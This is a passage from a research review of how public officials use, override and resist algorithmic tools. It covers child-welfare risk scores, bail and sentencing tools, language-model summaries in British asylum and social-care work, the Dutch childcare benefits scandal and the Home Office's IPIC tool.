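|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, but too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct or too high | About 30% |
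| All reports marked "mandatory" | 66% |
| Reports marked "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

The workers noticed something wrong with many of the low scores. They were probably right to act, because among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators who decided on services may have shared the call workers' views, so this is not a fully independent check.

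The workers did take some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they referred for investigation 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the "mandatory" mark. Afterwards, they referred 71 percent. The share of all reports referred stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county investigated as many as it had staff for. The tool seems to have changed which families the county investigated, but not how many.

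De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that human reviewers can guard against faulty scores if they are free to contradict them. The figures support this with some qualifications. Workers still followed 57 percent of the mistaken marks and sent those reports for investigation. Except among the highest scores, they did not clearly distinguish scores that were too high from correct ones. They were better at noticing danger that the tool had missed than at dismissing false warnings. This could be because workers have more to fear from overlooking an abused child than from ordering a needless visit.

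This fault was also unusually easy to catch. A wrongly returned zero matters only for a family that has a history, and the call worker could still read that history in the county's data system. Halim could have checked the landlord's letter in the same way, but did not have the time. The workers had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after the tool's arrival would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data. They suspect that a list of reasons next to the score might have made things worse, because workers who trusted the list would have had less cause to open the original records.

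Call workers in Allegheny needed a supervisor's approval to override a "mandatory" mark, much as Polish counsellors needed to give a written reason to change a profile. Yet the call workers overrode 34 percent of these marks, while the counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of profiles. The effort of overriding therefore cannot explain the Polish rate by itself. Allegheny's workers also had a strong reason to turn some reports away, because the county could not investigate them all, whereas Polish counsellors finished work sooner if they accepted every profile.

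### Comparing judges with the algorithm they overrode

Recalculating a score can reveal a fault in the software, but finding out whether officials improve on software that works as intended requires data on outcomes. In the working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a risk assessment recommended release or detention. The judges responded to the recommendations but often overrode them. The study counted an outcome as bad if a released defendant missed court or was arrested again.

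A more lenient judge will usually have more bad outcomes because she releases more people. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 75 percent of her defendants, they ask how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 75 percent with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody can look this number up, because some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail and had no chance to misbehave. Angelova and colleagues estimate it by using the near-random way in which the court assigns cases to judges, which means that different judges get similar defendants:

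1. They take all defendants at or below a certain risk score. Some judges release nearly all of them and others release fewer. The researchers trace how the rate of bad outcomes changes with the share released, and extend the trend to the point where everyone in the group goes free.
2. They repeat this for many cut-off scores, until they have an algorithmic counterpart for each judge's release rate.
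3. They count how many judges did better or worse than their counterpart, allowing for chance.

An example with invented figures shows the first step. Three judges release 70, 80 and 90 percent of the defendants below the cut-off, and 13, 14 and 15 percent of those they release misbehave. If the trend is a straight line, a judge who released all of them would have a misbehaviour rate of 16 percent. Suppose defendants below the cut-off make up 75 percent of all defendants. Another judge also releases 75 percent of all defendants, but partly different people, and 18.4 percent of them misbehave. That is 2.4 percentage points worse than the algorithm would have done.

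Angelova and colleagues found that bad outcomes rose by an average of 15 percent when judges overrode the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random which cases to override.

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court administrator who ranked the judges by override rate could not have told the two groups apart. The groups also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, though the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

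The skilled judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they attached more importance than the less skilled judges to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to things that predict little, such as an address in another state. They were also much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in reaction to an unrelated violent arrest. Albright cites this reaction as a sign that judges fear scrutiny, but Angelova and colleagues read it as a failure to filter out noise. Both explanations are consistent with the finding that these detentions did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

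The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the trend continues beyond the shares of defendants that judges released. Angelova and colleagues extended it in several ways, including one that stopped at the most lenient judge's release rate, and got similar results. The second is that judges should care only about misconduct. The law in this city requires this of bail judges, and the results also held for narrower definitions of misconduct. Many officials have broader duties. A housing office must consider hardship and entitlement as well as the risk of overpayment, so if Halim overrides a score because a family would lose its home, he has not necessarily made a poor prediction.

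### Why the studies favour different policies

De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend giving officials autonomy. Angelova and colleagues think most judges in their setting might do better to follow the algorithm strictly, although they would like the others to learn from the best 10 percent. The studies measured different things, so they do not contradict each other.

The Allegheny study compared call workers' decisions with the score the tool should have shown. A worker who departed from a faulty score and came closer to the intended one counts as a success, whether or not she could improve on the intended score. In the bail study, the tool worked as designed, and judges had to predict behaviour more accurately than it did. A call worker can find a missing case history by reading the file, but predicting who will come to court is hard for anyone, and a judge rarely learns whether her theory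 about out-of-state addresses is right.

The same official could therefore correct some errors and introduce others. Suppose that a caseworker notices and corrects 60 percent of the results that rest on faulty data, but that her other overrides add 15 errors per 1,000 files with sound data. If ten files in 1,000 contain faulty data, she removes six errors and adds about 15. If 100 do, she removes 60 and adds about 14. With these invented figures, her overrides reduce the total number of errors when more than about 24 files in 1,000 contain faulty data.

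An agency with poor data thus needs its officials' judgment more than one with good data does. It could also treat the two kinds of override differently. Halim might correct an outdated register entry with a click, attaching the landlord's letter, and write a longer note only when he thinks the model's assessment is wrong for someone whose data are correct. Neither study tested such a rule, but it would at least make facts the easiest thing to contest, and officials seem to be good at checking them.

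### What an authority would have to record

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that agencies should have to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a tool. Most of that evidence has to come from records that agencies don't routinely keep.

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The output as the official saw it, with its inputs and the software version | Whether faulty data caused an error, and whether an update changed the override rate |
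| Every change that officials make to the inputs | Workarounds like those in Poland |
| Files that never received an output | How many decisions the override rate leaves out |
| The official's own view before seeing the output, for a random sample | Which decisions the output changed |
| The final act, the direction of any override and any reversal by a supervisor | Who departed from the output, and in whose favour |
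| An independent review of a random sample, including cases of agreement | How often the tool and the officials were wrong |
| Appeals and later outcomes | Whether overrides were improvements |
| How the office assigns files to officials | Whether a comparison between officials is fair |

Many files can be missing, and the immigration audit found no risk assessment for a third of detained people. The Allegheny study was possible because the researchers had the first record, the scores that staff had actually seen. Without it, nobody could have told which decisions staff had made when shown a wrong score.

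Even a complete set of these records would not directly show what officials would have decided without the tool. An authority could estimate this by withholding the output from a random tenth of files. If caseworkers refuse 30 percent of claims with a recommendation and 26 percent without one, the recommendation adds a net four refusals per 100 claims. It may have changed more than four decisions, for example by causing ten refusals and preventing six. Knowing officials' views before they saw the output would help to reveal these changes. Withholding a score only returns officials to the way the office worked before, unlike deliberately showing call workers wrong scores, which De-Arteaga and colleagues consider unethical.

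Later outcomes also need careful reading. Most people in Poland's profile III got no help, so many of them presumably stayed unemployed, and the ministry could have taken this as proof that the software had classified them correctly. A fair test would have involved giving some of them the programmes open to profile II.

Keeping such records may change what officials do. The Polish software notified counsellors that it logged every override, and they became reluctant to override it. The freelancers in Almog's study also changed their behaviour when an evaluator could see how often they relied on the AI. An authority could reduce this effect by logging agreement as fully as disagreement, and by giving the data to an outside evaluator who removes the names before any supervisor sees them.

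## Interviews and workplace observation: how officials use and resist automated outputs

A case record can show that an official signed a refusal after four minutes, but not that he doubted it and signed because his manager had complained about the backlog. Researchers can learn this by interviewing officials or watching them work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) used both methods. The researchers attended an agency's meetings before interviewing 20 participants, so they could ask about frustrations they had already noticed. A caseworker may answer a general question about algorithms by repeating office policy, but that is harder when the question is about a complaint she recently made.

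Neither interviews nor observation shows how common a practice is. If 18 of 20 interviewees describe a workaround, they don't necessarily use it in 90 percent of their cases. Officials also can't report an influence they haven't noticed, and the participants in Green and Chen's experiment didn't seem to notice how a risk score affected them.

Interviews are also a poor guide to what happens to citizens. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, randomly varied which families' risk scores staff could see. Access to the score reduced harm to children and narrowed disparities. With the score, staff did not investigate more of the high-scoring families or fewer of the low-scoring ones, as they would have if they had followed it mechanically. Instead, their discussions shifted towards topics that complemented the tool's data. An observer might have noticed this shift, but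 only the random allocation could show that children were safer.

### Judges who ignored the tool

In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a tool that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend. It adds up points for age, past convictions and similar facts, to a maximum of 18, but the judge never sees the total. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge order a report on the defendant before sentencing. Otherwise it shows "NA". The state's sentencing commission hoped that these reports would help judges find people suited to alternative sentences.

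*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) draws on interviews with 23 criminal justice staff, including 15 judges from five counties. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report.

Most often, the judges did not find the tool useful. They had fixed habits and none wanted to change. Some ordered reports in every trial case, some only in serious ones and some almost never. Nearly half found little of value in the reports, which in many counties contain what a judge can learn by talking to the defendant. Others didn't know where on the form the recommendation appeared. One could not believe that the county used such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. Delay was another objection, since a report can take 60 days or more and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. One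 judge refused to keep anyone there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

About half the judges worried that the tool did not account for the defendant's humanity, and some suspected racial bias. But these doubts tended to come up later in the interviews, and most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing. Pruss therefore thinks distrust of algorithms explains less about how the judges treated the tool than organisational factors do. She points to county customs about reports, poor communication with judges, and the commission's decision to hide the risk score after years of public criticism, which meant the tool provided little information.

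Only 17 percent of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to take part. They were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, some of whom declined because they knew nothing about this one, so the sample may understate how widely judges ignored it. Pruss also says her activism against such technology shaped her questions. However, an analysis by the commission that built the tool supports her main finding, as it found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

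Pruss calls the judges' behaviour a form of professional resistance. That fits a judge who read the recommendation and rejected it, but not one who never knew it was there. A researcher could not have distinguished the two from case records, and might even have concluded that judges were following the recommendations. A judge who orders a report in every trial case would appear to follow every "Additional Information" recommendation on the form without having read any of them.

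### Caseworkers who changed the inputs

Foster-care staff in the American Midwest were less free to ignore their tool, because state law required them to use it. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child-welfare agency that serves about 900 families. They attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people, including caseworkers, supervisors and programme directors.

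One of the agency's tools, CANS, began as an assessment of a child's mental health. A caseworker scores the child's behaviour over the past 30 days, and an algorithm recommends a level of foster care. The state later also used the scores to calculate foster parents' payments. If the parents thought the payment was too low, caseworkers raised the scores until the algorithm produced a higher payment. A supervisor said that case managers, and even supervisors, were "kind of pressured into scoring children higher". Half of the interviewees said that new caseworkers learned how to do this from colleagues and experience.

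Caseworkers had a defensible reason for inflating the score. They reassessed each child every six months, so foster parents who helped a child recover could lose income. If the family then gave the child up, the child would suffer another move. But the inflated score remains on file, where the next caseworker may take it as evidence of how ill the child is.

A proper assessment includes interviews with teachers and others who know the child, but because of high caseloads, staff spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial interest in the result. The agency also linked caseworkers' yearly performance reviews to how promptly they submitted the assessments. Like the Polish job-centre staff who chose answers with a profile in mind, these caseworkers used their discretion before the algorithm produced its recommendation, so the final payment would always match it.

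The same people spoke well of another tool, 7ei, which they used in all 55 meetings. A team discusses seven aspects of a child's life, such as relationships and the caregiver's capacity, scores each one and plans what to do. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 liked the open discussion it allowed. The agency's leaders had resisted combining the seven scores into one index, because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single number. The teamwork may explain why staff liked 7ei, but so may the fact that it had no payment attached, and the fieldwork cannot separate the two.

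### Combining a score with what staff know

In other child-welfare offices, staff add a score to a judgement they are already making. For *Sibyl* (2021), researchers watched screeners in a Colorado county, who did not yet have a score, decide which reports of abuse to investigate. A team spent five to ten minutes on a case, much of it listing and weighing the facts that raised or lowered the risk. Screeners given a score in such a meeting can compare it with the facts they have just discussed, whereas a caseworker on her own may have only the score.

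De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the tool in Allegheny County was meant to condense hundreds of items of data that call workers could not systematically read for each report. The workers still used their own judgement, both when a fault produced wrong scores and at other times. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) confirms an earlier finding that racial disparities in investigations were smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been if the tool had decided alone.

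It is less clear whether the workers were also more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percent more accurate, and in the second it was 2 percent less accurate. The researchers no longer think their analyses support a clear conclusion. Researchers can use fieldwork to describe in detail how staff combine a score with their own knowledge, but in this case even the outcome data did not show whether doing so makes predictions more accurate.

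### What the builders of tools worry about

Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people in five countries in late 2016 who worked in fields such as tax, policing, justice and child protection. Most built machine-learning tools for public bodies or managed such projects. They knew what they had designed and what users had told them, but they could describe only second-hand how an official working alone handles a case. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, since many public bodies forbid recording and people speak more freely without it.

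The interviewees worried about both over-reliance and under-reliance. A modeller in a justice ministry said that staff might use an output only when it matched their intuition, a pattern known as selective adherence. The head of one police project let officers choose among the top predictions because he expected them to resent being told where to go. Another project head said that motorcycle officers were happy to be sent from one high-risk place to the next, while helicopter pilots, who were used to choosing their own route, were reluctant. Staff may object more to losing a choice they used to have than to the advice itself.

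Selten and colleagues found that Dutch officers trusted advice more when it matched their professional judgement. But such agreement did not always make a tool popular. Some police users were disappointed by crime maps that looked like those their analysts already drew, although the software saved several days of work. These findings are compatible because officials can trust a tool that repeats what they know and still see no reason to consult it.

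Managers sometimes gave staff instructions that were hard to reconcile. At one regional police force, the ethics committee advised working through a ranked list of vulnerable victims in order, while the head of analytics stressed that professional judgement "always overrides the system". An officer cannot follow both instructions if they think the seventh person on the list is in more danger than the first.

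A tax agency told its auditors what the model predicted and for what kind of business, but not which indicators had raised a particular firm's risk. The head of analytics feared that auditors would otherwise follow their own reading of the indicators and ignore the model's result, which the agency could check for bias. Withholding the indicators may prevent this kind of misuse, but an auditor who doesn't know why the model flagged a firm has little basis for contesting the result.

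### When the output is prose

An official can disagree with a score by choosing a different number. A summary or a draft contains nothing as definite to disagree with. The official can add or delete a sentence, but the final document will rarely show the change.

Early reports from social services are mostly favourable. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a design study with practitioners, participants found the generated drafts of case reports good enough to "copy and paste". One worker said a generated assessment made her think of points she should probably look into and might have missed, so a draft can broaden an official's view of a case. Junior staff especially appreciated the guidance with unfamiliar tasks, and some participants suggested the tool could act as a supervisor for newcomers. But newcomers are also the least likely to notice what an experienced colleague would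 have added to a draft.

For *Fault Lines*, a British study from June 2026, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar bodies about AI in local government, with a focus on children with special educational needs. One interviewee described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", which the social worker noticed because she read it. The interviewee thought the social worker's client might otherwise not have received the right care plan.

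The story is second-hand, and nobody knows how many similar errors pass unnoticed, because people can report only the ones they catch. Interviewees also said that council staff secretly pasted case notes into public chatbots. One said their council's ChatGPT traffic had increased by over a thousand users a month. Secret use makes oversight harder, because a manager who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a summary has no reason to ask whether anyone checked it.

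The interviewees raised a different worry about care and education plans. Parents feared that "all the plans will start looking the same". Each plan could pass a check for factual errors and still not meet the legal requirement to describe the particular child.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied tools that turn recordings of social workers' conversations into notes. It held 39 interviews with frontline social workers and senior managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Social workers welcomed the time saved. But CARE (2026), a British charity, reports that the research also found a risk of false details and "gibberish" in people's care records, including some erroneous warnings of suicidal thoughts. CARE reports that 85 local authorities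 use such tools for social care. The interviews show that these errors occur, but don't measure how often.

### Error rates and time saved in asylum cases

Officials at the Home Office, the ministry that decides British asylum claims, read interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. In 2024 the ministry tested two language-model tools, one that summarises these transcripts and one that finds and summarises policy information about the countries people have fled. It published figures from these trials in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

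| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| References to the source | No | Yes, in most answers |
| Users with doubts | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 5% not confident in its accuracy |

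Specialists checked every interview summary before officials saw it and removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then compared a sample of decisions made with and without the summaries and found their quality similar. This suggests that the summaries that passed the check did not make decisions worse, but it is little evidence of what would happen if officials received all of them. An official who decides four cases a week would then get a flawed summary about once every three weeks. Many claimants would be affected, but the official might see errors too rarely to keep checking for them.

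The 23 minutes saved also don't account for the specialists' time. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32 percent, means that officials spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and about 49 with one. They were evidently still reading the transcript, which may be why the summaries did no visible harm. An office under pressure to save more time could do so only by having officials read less.

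No interviewee thought the summary had influenced a decision. But there were only 11 interviewees, and people who have read a summary can't easily tell how they would have read the transcript without it. The survey was also small, with 26 responses from the first phase, so the 23 percent who were not fully confident were probably six people. All the methods relied on self-reporting, and the Home Office calls for a larger evaluation. The minister Alex Norris still described both tools as pilots in an answer to Parliament on 24 March 2026, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

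The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, objects that saving time this way may reduce accuracy, especially when the interviewee's first language is not English, and that human checking adds work. The pilot is some evidence against the second objection, since officials reported saving time even though they were still reading. The evidence would be stronger if the time-saving figure included the specialists who checked the summaries.

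In *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Gomes (2026) reports larger savings in two internal control units in Brazil's Federal District that trained staff to draft documents with free chatbots. Average processing time fell by 18.2 percent in one, from about 17.9 days to 14.7, and by half in the other, where every draft had to pass a three-step human review. Gomes discloses that he designed and taught the training and managed both units. He compares one year with the next, so other changes in the units may explain part of the gain. According to the first unit's report, which he signed, nobody reported any AI-related problems, but errors may have gone unnoticed.

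### How an omission shapes a decision

Suppose an asylum seeker says on page 12 of her interview that the police questioned her brother, and on page 41 that they later came back for her. The automated summary reads "police questioned a family member". Every sentence in the summary is true, but it omits that the police came back for her, and her claim depends on whether she herself is in danger. An official who starts from the summary takes this to be a case about the brother. He may skim page 41, or write in the refusal that she described no direct threat.

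According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law website, both of the Home Office's tools "create new text" for the official instead of indexing the existing text, and so "funnel" and "filter" the source. An index would send the official to the source pages, but a summary does some of the weighing for the official, because choosing what to leave out involves deciding what matters.

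If Dora's summary had said that the police questioned her father, the official could have searched the transcript for "father" and found the mistake in a minute. But the summary left out the landlord's letter, so nothing in it would have prompted him to search for one. Some officials in the pilot complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript the information came from. References would help them check what a summary contains, but would not help them find what it leaves out. A page number after every statement might even make an incomplete summary look thoroughly checked.

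An omission from a summary can also hide the official's reliance on the tool. If he had rejected a recommendation to grant asylum, the record would show an override. Here there is no recommendation to override, and he writes the decision in his own words from an incomplete account of the case. An agency could detect the effect by withholding summaries from a random share of files, as it could with scores.

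### When officials resist

No study here varied the conditions under which officials resist one at a time, so the evidence comes from comparing workplaces that differ in many ways, but what officials did seems to depend on what they controlled. Pennsylvania's judges could decide without the tool, and they ignored it. The foster-care staff had no authority over the payment formula, but they filled in the scores it used and changed those. Officials who control neither the result nor the inputs can only comply or object.

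The judges' professional standing made it easy for them to refuse the tool's recommendations, but did not make them examine those recommendations. One judge said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Seven of the 15 told Pruss that they sentenced better than other judges. Such confidence can protect defendants if the tool is bad, but it can also keep them from benefiting from a good one.

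Officials who are short of time tend to do whatever is quicker, which can mean either following the automated output or ignoring it. In Pennsylvania, ignoring the tool took no time, while following it meant waiting for a report. In Halim's office, signing is quicker than checking. Only correcting an output carefully always takes time, because somebody has to compare it with the facts of the case.

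The comparison also requires access to those facts. The social worker who caught Copilot's mistake had the original assessment. With a transcription tool, the original is a conversation, and the social worker who was there can compare the note with her memory, at least for a few days. If the council keeps no recording, a colleague who takes over the case a year later has only the note and cannot tell from it that a warning of suicidal thoughts is false.

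Supervisors can make all of this easier or harder. At the foster-care agency, supervisors felt the same pressure to produce an acceptable payment as their staff, so a caseworker who insisted on an honest score could expect little help. The Ada Lovelace study, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, reports that British social workers accept full responsibility for what transcription tools produce but differ widely on how reliable the tools are and what human oversight involves. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports that they may also face professional or legal consequences for errors in the notes. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the power or ability to act. A supervisor who wanted staff to correct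 summaries would have to count the reading as part of the job and reduce caseloads to match. Few councils that bought the tool to save money will want to do that.

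## Inquiries and audits: Dutch childcare benefits and British immigration enforcement

Parliaments and regulators can demand documents that interviewers rarely see, such as scorecards, internal memos and training manuals, but they mostly do so after something has gone wrong. In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and most of the accusations were false. In Britain, a campaign group used freedom of information law to obtain manuals for software that suggests what immigration officials should do next.

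In the Dutch childcare benefits case, officials who reviewed the flagged claims generally did not see the algorithm's score, even though the case is famous as an algorithm scandal. In British immigration enforcement, officials see a recommendation and reportedly have to explain why if they reject it, but it is unclear how much this affects their decisions.

### How the Dutch model chose claims

The tax authority's benefits department pays childcare benefit in advance, month by month, to about 583,000 households. From April 2013 to November 2019 it used a "risk classification model" to decide which claims its staff should check first. The finance ministry described the process in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021):

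1. A parent applied for the benefit or reported a change, such as more hours of care. Software calculated the new amount and prepared a draft decision.
2. Once a month, before the drafts became formal decisions, the model gave each one a risk score from 0 to 1.
3. The department sent the drafts with the highest scores to its reviewers. The fewer reviewers it had available, the fewer drafts it sent.
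4. The new amount stayed on hold until a reviewer had finished. Drafts that nobody was reviewing became formal decisions automatically.

The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. The model also covered rent benefit. For the two benefits together, staff reviewed about 79,000 people the model had selected between 2014 and 2019, or roughly 1,100 a month.

Staff built the model from past claims that reviewers had found to be correct or incorrect. It compared each new claim with these examples on several dozen indicators, including income, benefit debts, single parenthood and the distance between home and childcare. It gave more weight to indicators that better separated correct claims from incorrect ones.

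The department later expanded the model's training examples with claims the model had selected. A reviewer's finding on one of these claims could therefore influence whom the model selected next. If reviewers marked claims as incorrect because a document was missing, the model might learn to select parents who struggle with paperwork. This is a risk of the design, not a documented effect. The department also added some randomly selected claims, which would have limited the risk.

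### What the reviewer knew

According to the ministry's letter, reviewers did not know why a claim had been selected or what score it had received. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) had reached the same conclusion in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, based on what the tax authority told it. Reviewers compared the claim with the legal conditions and could phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to a counter.

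A reviewer who never saw the score of "0.9" could not anchor on it or defer to it. But she presumably knew that the system picked out doubtful claims, and might have opened the file expecting to find an error. She also could not tell whether the model had selected the claim for a poor reason. Suppose it had selected a mother mainly because her childminder lived 12 kilometres away. A reviewer who knew this could have asked about the distance, learned that the childminder lived near the mother's work, and closed the file. Without that information, the reviewer had to check everything. How reviewers interpreted a selection is unknown.

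The ministry later had to qualify its account. In a second letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the Ministerie van Financiën disclosed that a screening team had received the risk scores when it assessed reports of misuse. That team could pass the scores on to fraud teams and to staff who carried out one intensive form of manual review, so some officials may have known the score when they examined a parent's claim. The ministry ordered an outside investigation into how widely the scores had circulated.

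Selection could harm a parent before the reviewer made a decision. New applicants waited at least a month, and sometimes several, for their first payment, and some got into financial difficulty. If a parent did not send the documents, or the department did not record them properly, the department wrongly reduced the benefit.

In September 2021 the department decided to test a replacement on 500 rent benefit claims. The replacement selects a claim for a specific oddity, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. The reviewer knows the reason and tells the claimant. This makes the selection easier to contest, though it could lead a reviewer to look only at the rent and miss a mistake elsewhere.

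### Why a small error cost so much

The model selected which claims a reviewer would read, but other rules determined what happened when the reviewer found an error. A Dutch parliamentary committee examined those rules in *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020).

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a parent had not paid her full share, the department could set her benefit at zero and reclaim everything it had paid. The committee calls this the "all or nothing" approach. Suppose, with invented figures, that childcare costs 12,000 euros a year, the benefit covers 10,000 and the mother pays only 1,800 of the remaining 2,000. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she has to repay 10,000 euros. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would cover the same share of the 11,800 euros actually paid, or 9,833 euros, and she would have to repay 167.

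If the department also thought malice or gross negligence was likely, it refused her a personal repayment plan. She then had to repay the 10,000 euros in 24 instalments of about 417 euros. Parents who could not pay risked losing their cars or homes.

The reviewer in this example correctly finds a shortfall of 200 euros and applies her office's rule, so she shows no automation bias. With a perfectly accurate model, she would have found more such shortfalls.

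The law was rigid partly by choice. In 2004 government advisers recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases, but the cabinet rejected it, in effect because a department with so many payments had to process them mechanically. The department and the courts then made matters worse. According to the committee, the administrative courts helped sustain a ruthless application of the law that went beyond what it prescribed. The courts abandoned the all-or-nothing approach only in October 2019.

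Managers also had a financial reason to be strict. In 2013 the department received 25 million euros for extra checks, on the understanding that it would recoup the money every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. A review that ended with a parent receiving the full amount did not help meet that target. The department worked on this basis until 2019.

Many parents were affected by another part of the system, the investigations by an anti-fraud team called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF). The team looked for organisers of large-scale fraud, often at childcare organisations. When it suspected a childcare organisation, the department stopped payments to the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before anyone had investigated them individually.

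| Part of the system | What it did to parents | Who chose or upheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Selected them for review and delayed payment | Benefits department |
| Group investigations | Stopped payments to all parents at a suspected organisation | Anti-fraud managers |
| No hardship clause | Left no general exception for extreme cases | Cabinet and parliament |
| All-or-nothing recovery | Made a small shortfall cost the whole benefit | Benefits department and, until October 2019, the courts |
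| Presumption of malice or gross negligence | Ruled out a personal repayment plan | Benefits department |
| Savings target | Gave managers a reason to reduce awards | Finance ministry and the department's directorate |

The dates help to separate these causes, because the department was already stopping payments to whole groups of parents, and setting their benefit at zero for small errors, before it introduced the model in 2013. If it had scrapped the model in 2014 and changed nothing else, the group investigations would have continued, and reviewers would have applied the same harsh rule to other parents. Far fewer families would have faced ruinous debts if the department had kept the model but reclaimed only the money parents were not entitled to, although the delays and the discrimination would have remained.

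The model still did harm of its own by directing a harsh rule at the people least able to bear it. The ministry found that single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below 20,000 euros were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit. It attributes part of this to the benefit, which pays most to people with low incomes, but does not rule out bias in the model.

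### Nationality and the popular account

The data protection authority's findings differ in an important respect from short accounts of the scandal, which often blame the algorithm for nearly everything. NL Times, for example, reports that the tax authority used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged families with dual nationality, which led to false accusations of fraud.

The model had an indicator for whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a "no" raised the score. A person with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch. A "no" could never get a claim selected by itself, because a high score required several indicators. The department removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors.

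The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, still found the nationality indicator unlawful and discriminatory. For most foreigners, the right to childcare benefit depends on whether they live in the country lawfully, and the model had no indicator for that. The authority held that the department could have used a less intrusive method than nationality. In 2021 it fined the finance minister a total of 2.75 million euros, partly for this indicator.

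Outside the model, the department unlawfully kept records of dual nationality, and fraud investigators requested this information when they looked into a group of parents. The regulator found that using applicants' nationality in these investigations was also discriminatory. According to DutchNews.nl (2021), the tax authority admitted that it had singled out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because they had dual nationality. The popular account is right that officials treated dual nationality as suspicious, but wrong that the model used it.

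In 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën drew attention to another indicator in the model, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the designers had included to estimate how long someone had been in the country. A naturalised citizen who had arrived recently would have had a new number. The model could therefore still have treated some dual nationals differently without using their second nationality.

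The model's contribution to the group investigations is also uncertain. The tax authority told the regulator that it used the scores only to add information to reports it already had, not to choose these cases. The ministry then told parliament in December 2021 that the department's CAF investigations had not used the model at all, but withdrew this statement four months later. The screening team that received the scores had helped decide when to open an investigation. A high score may have been the deciding factor in some cases, but nobody has established how many.

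The parliamentary committee blamed the legislation, its administration and the courts. It could not have blamed the model, because its remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality. Its report mentions the model mainly to repeat the data protection authority's findings, so the committee's emphasis on rigid law does not prove that the software was harmless.

### The British prioritisation tool

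The Home Office's tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), helps enforcement staff decide which case to work on next. A "business rule" searches the records for people who meet certain conditions and proposes an action to consider. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the software puts them in order. A caseworker then accepts or rejects each recommendation. According to Eastern Eye (2024), which drew on reporting by the Guardian, the Home Office was using IPIC in removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers.

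Privacy International, a British privacy charity, spent a year requesting documents about IPIC before it received redacted training materials. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports from these materials that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The charity fears that officials with heavy backlogs will accept recommendations because that is less work.

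The organisation making the claim about explanations has read the manuals, but it also opposes the tool. Others can check its reading because the redacted manuals are attached to Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

Polish job-centre staff faced the same inequality. How strongly it affects Home Office staff depends on details that the charity does not describe. Choosing "no longer relevant" from a list would take seconds, but having to write a paragraph for a manager to read could discourage all but the most confident caseworkers.

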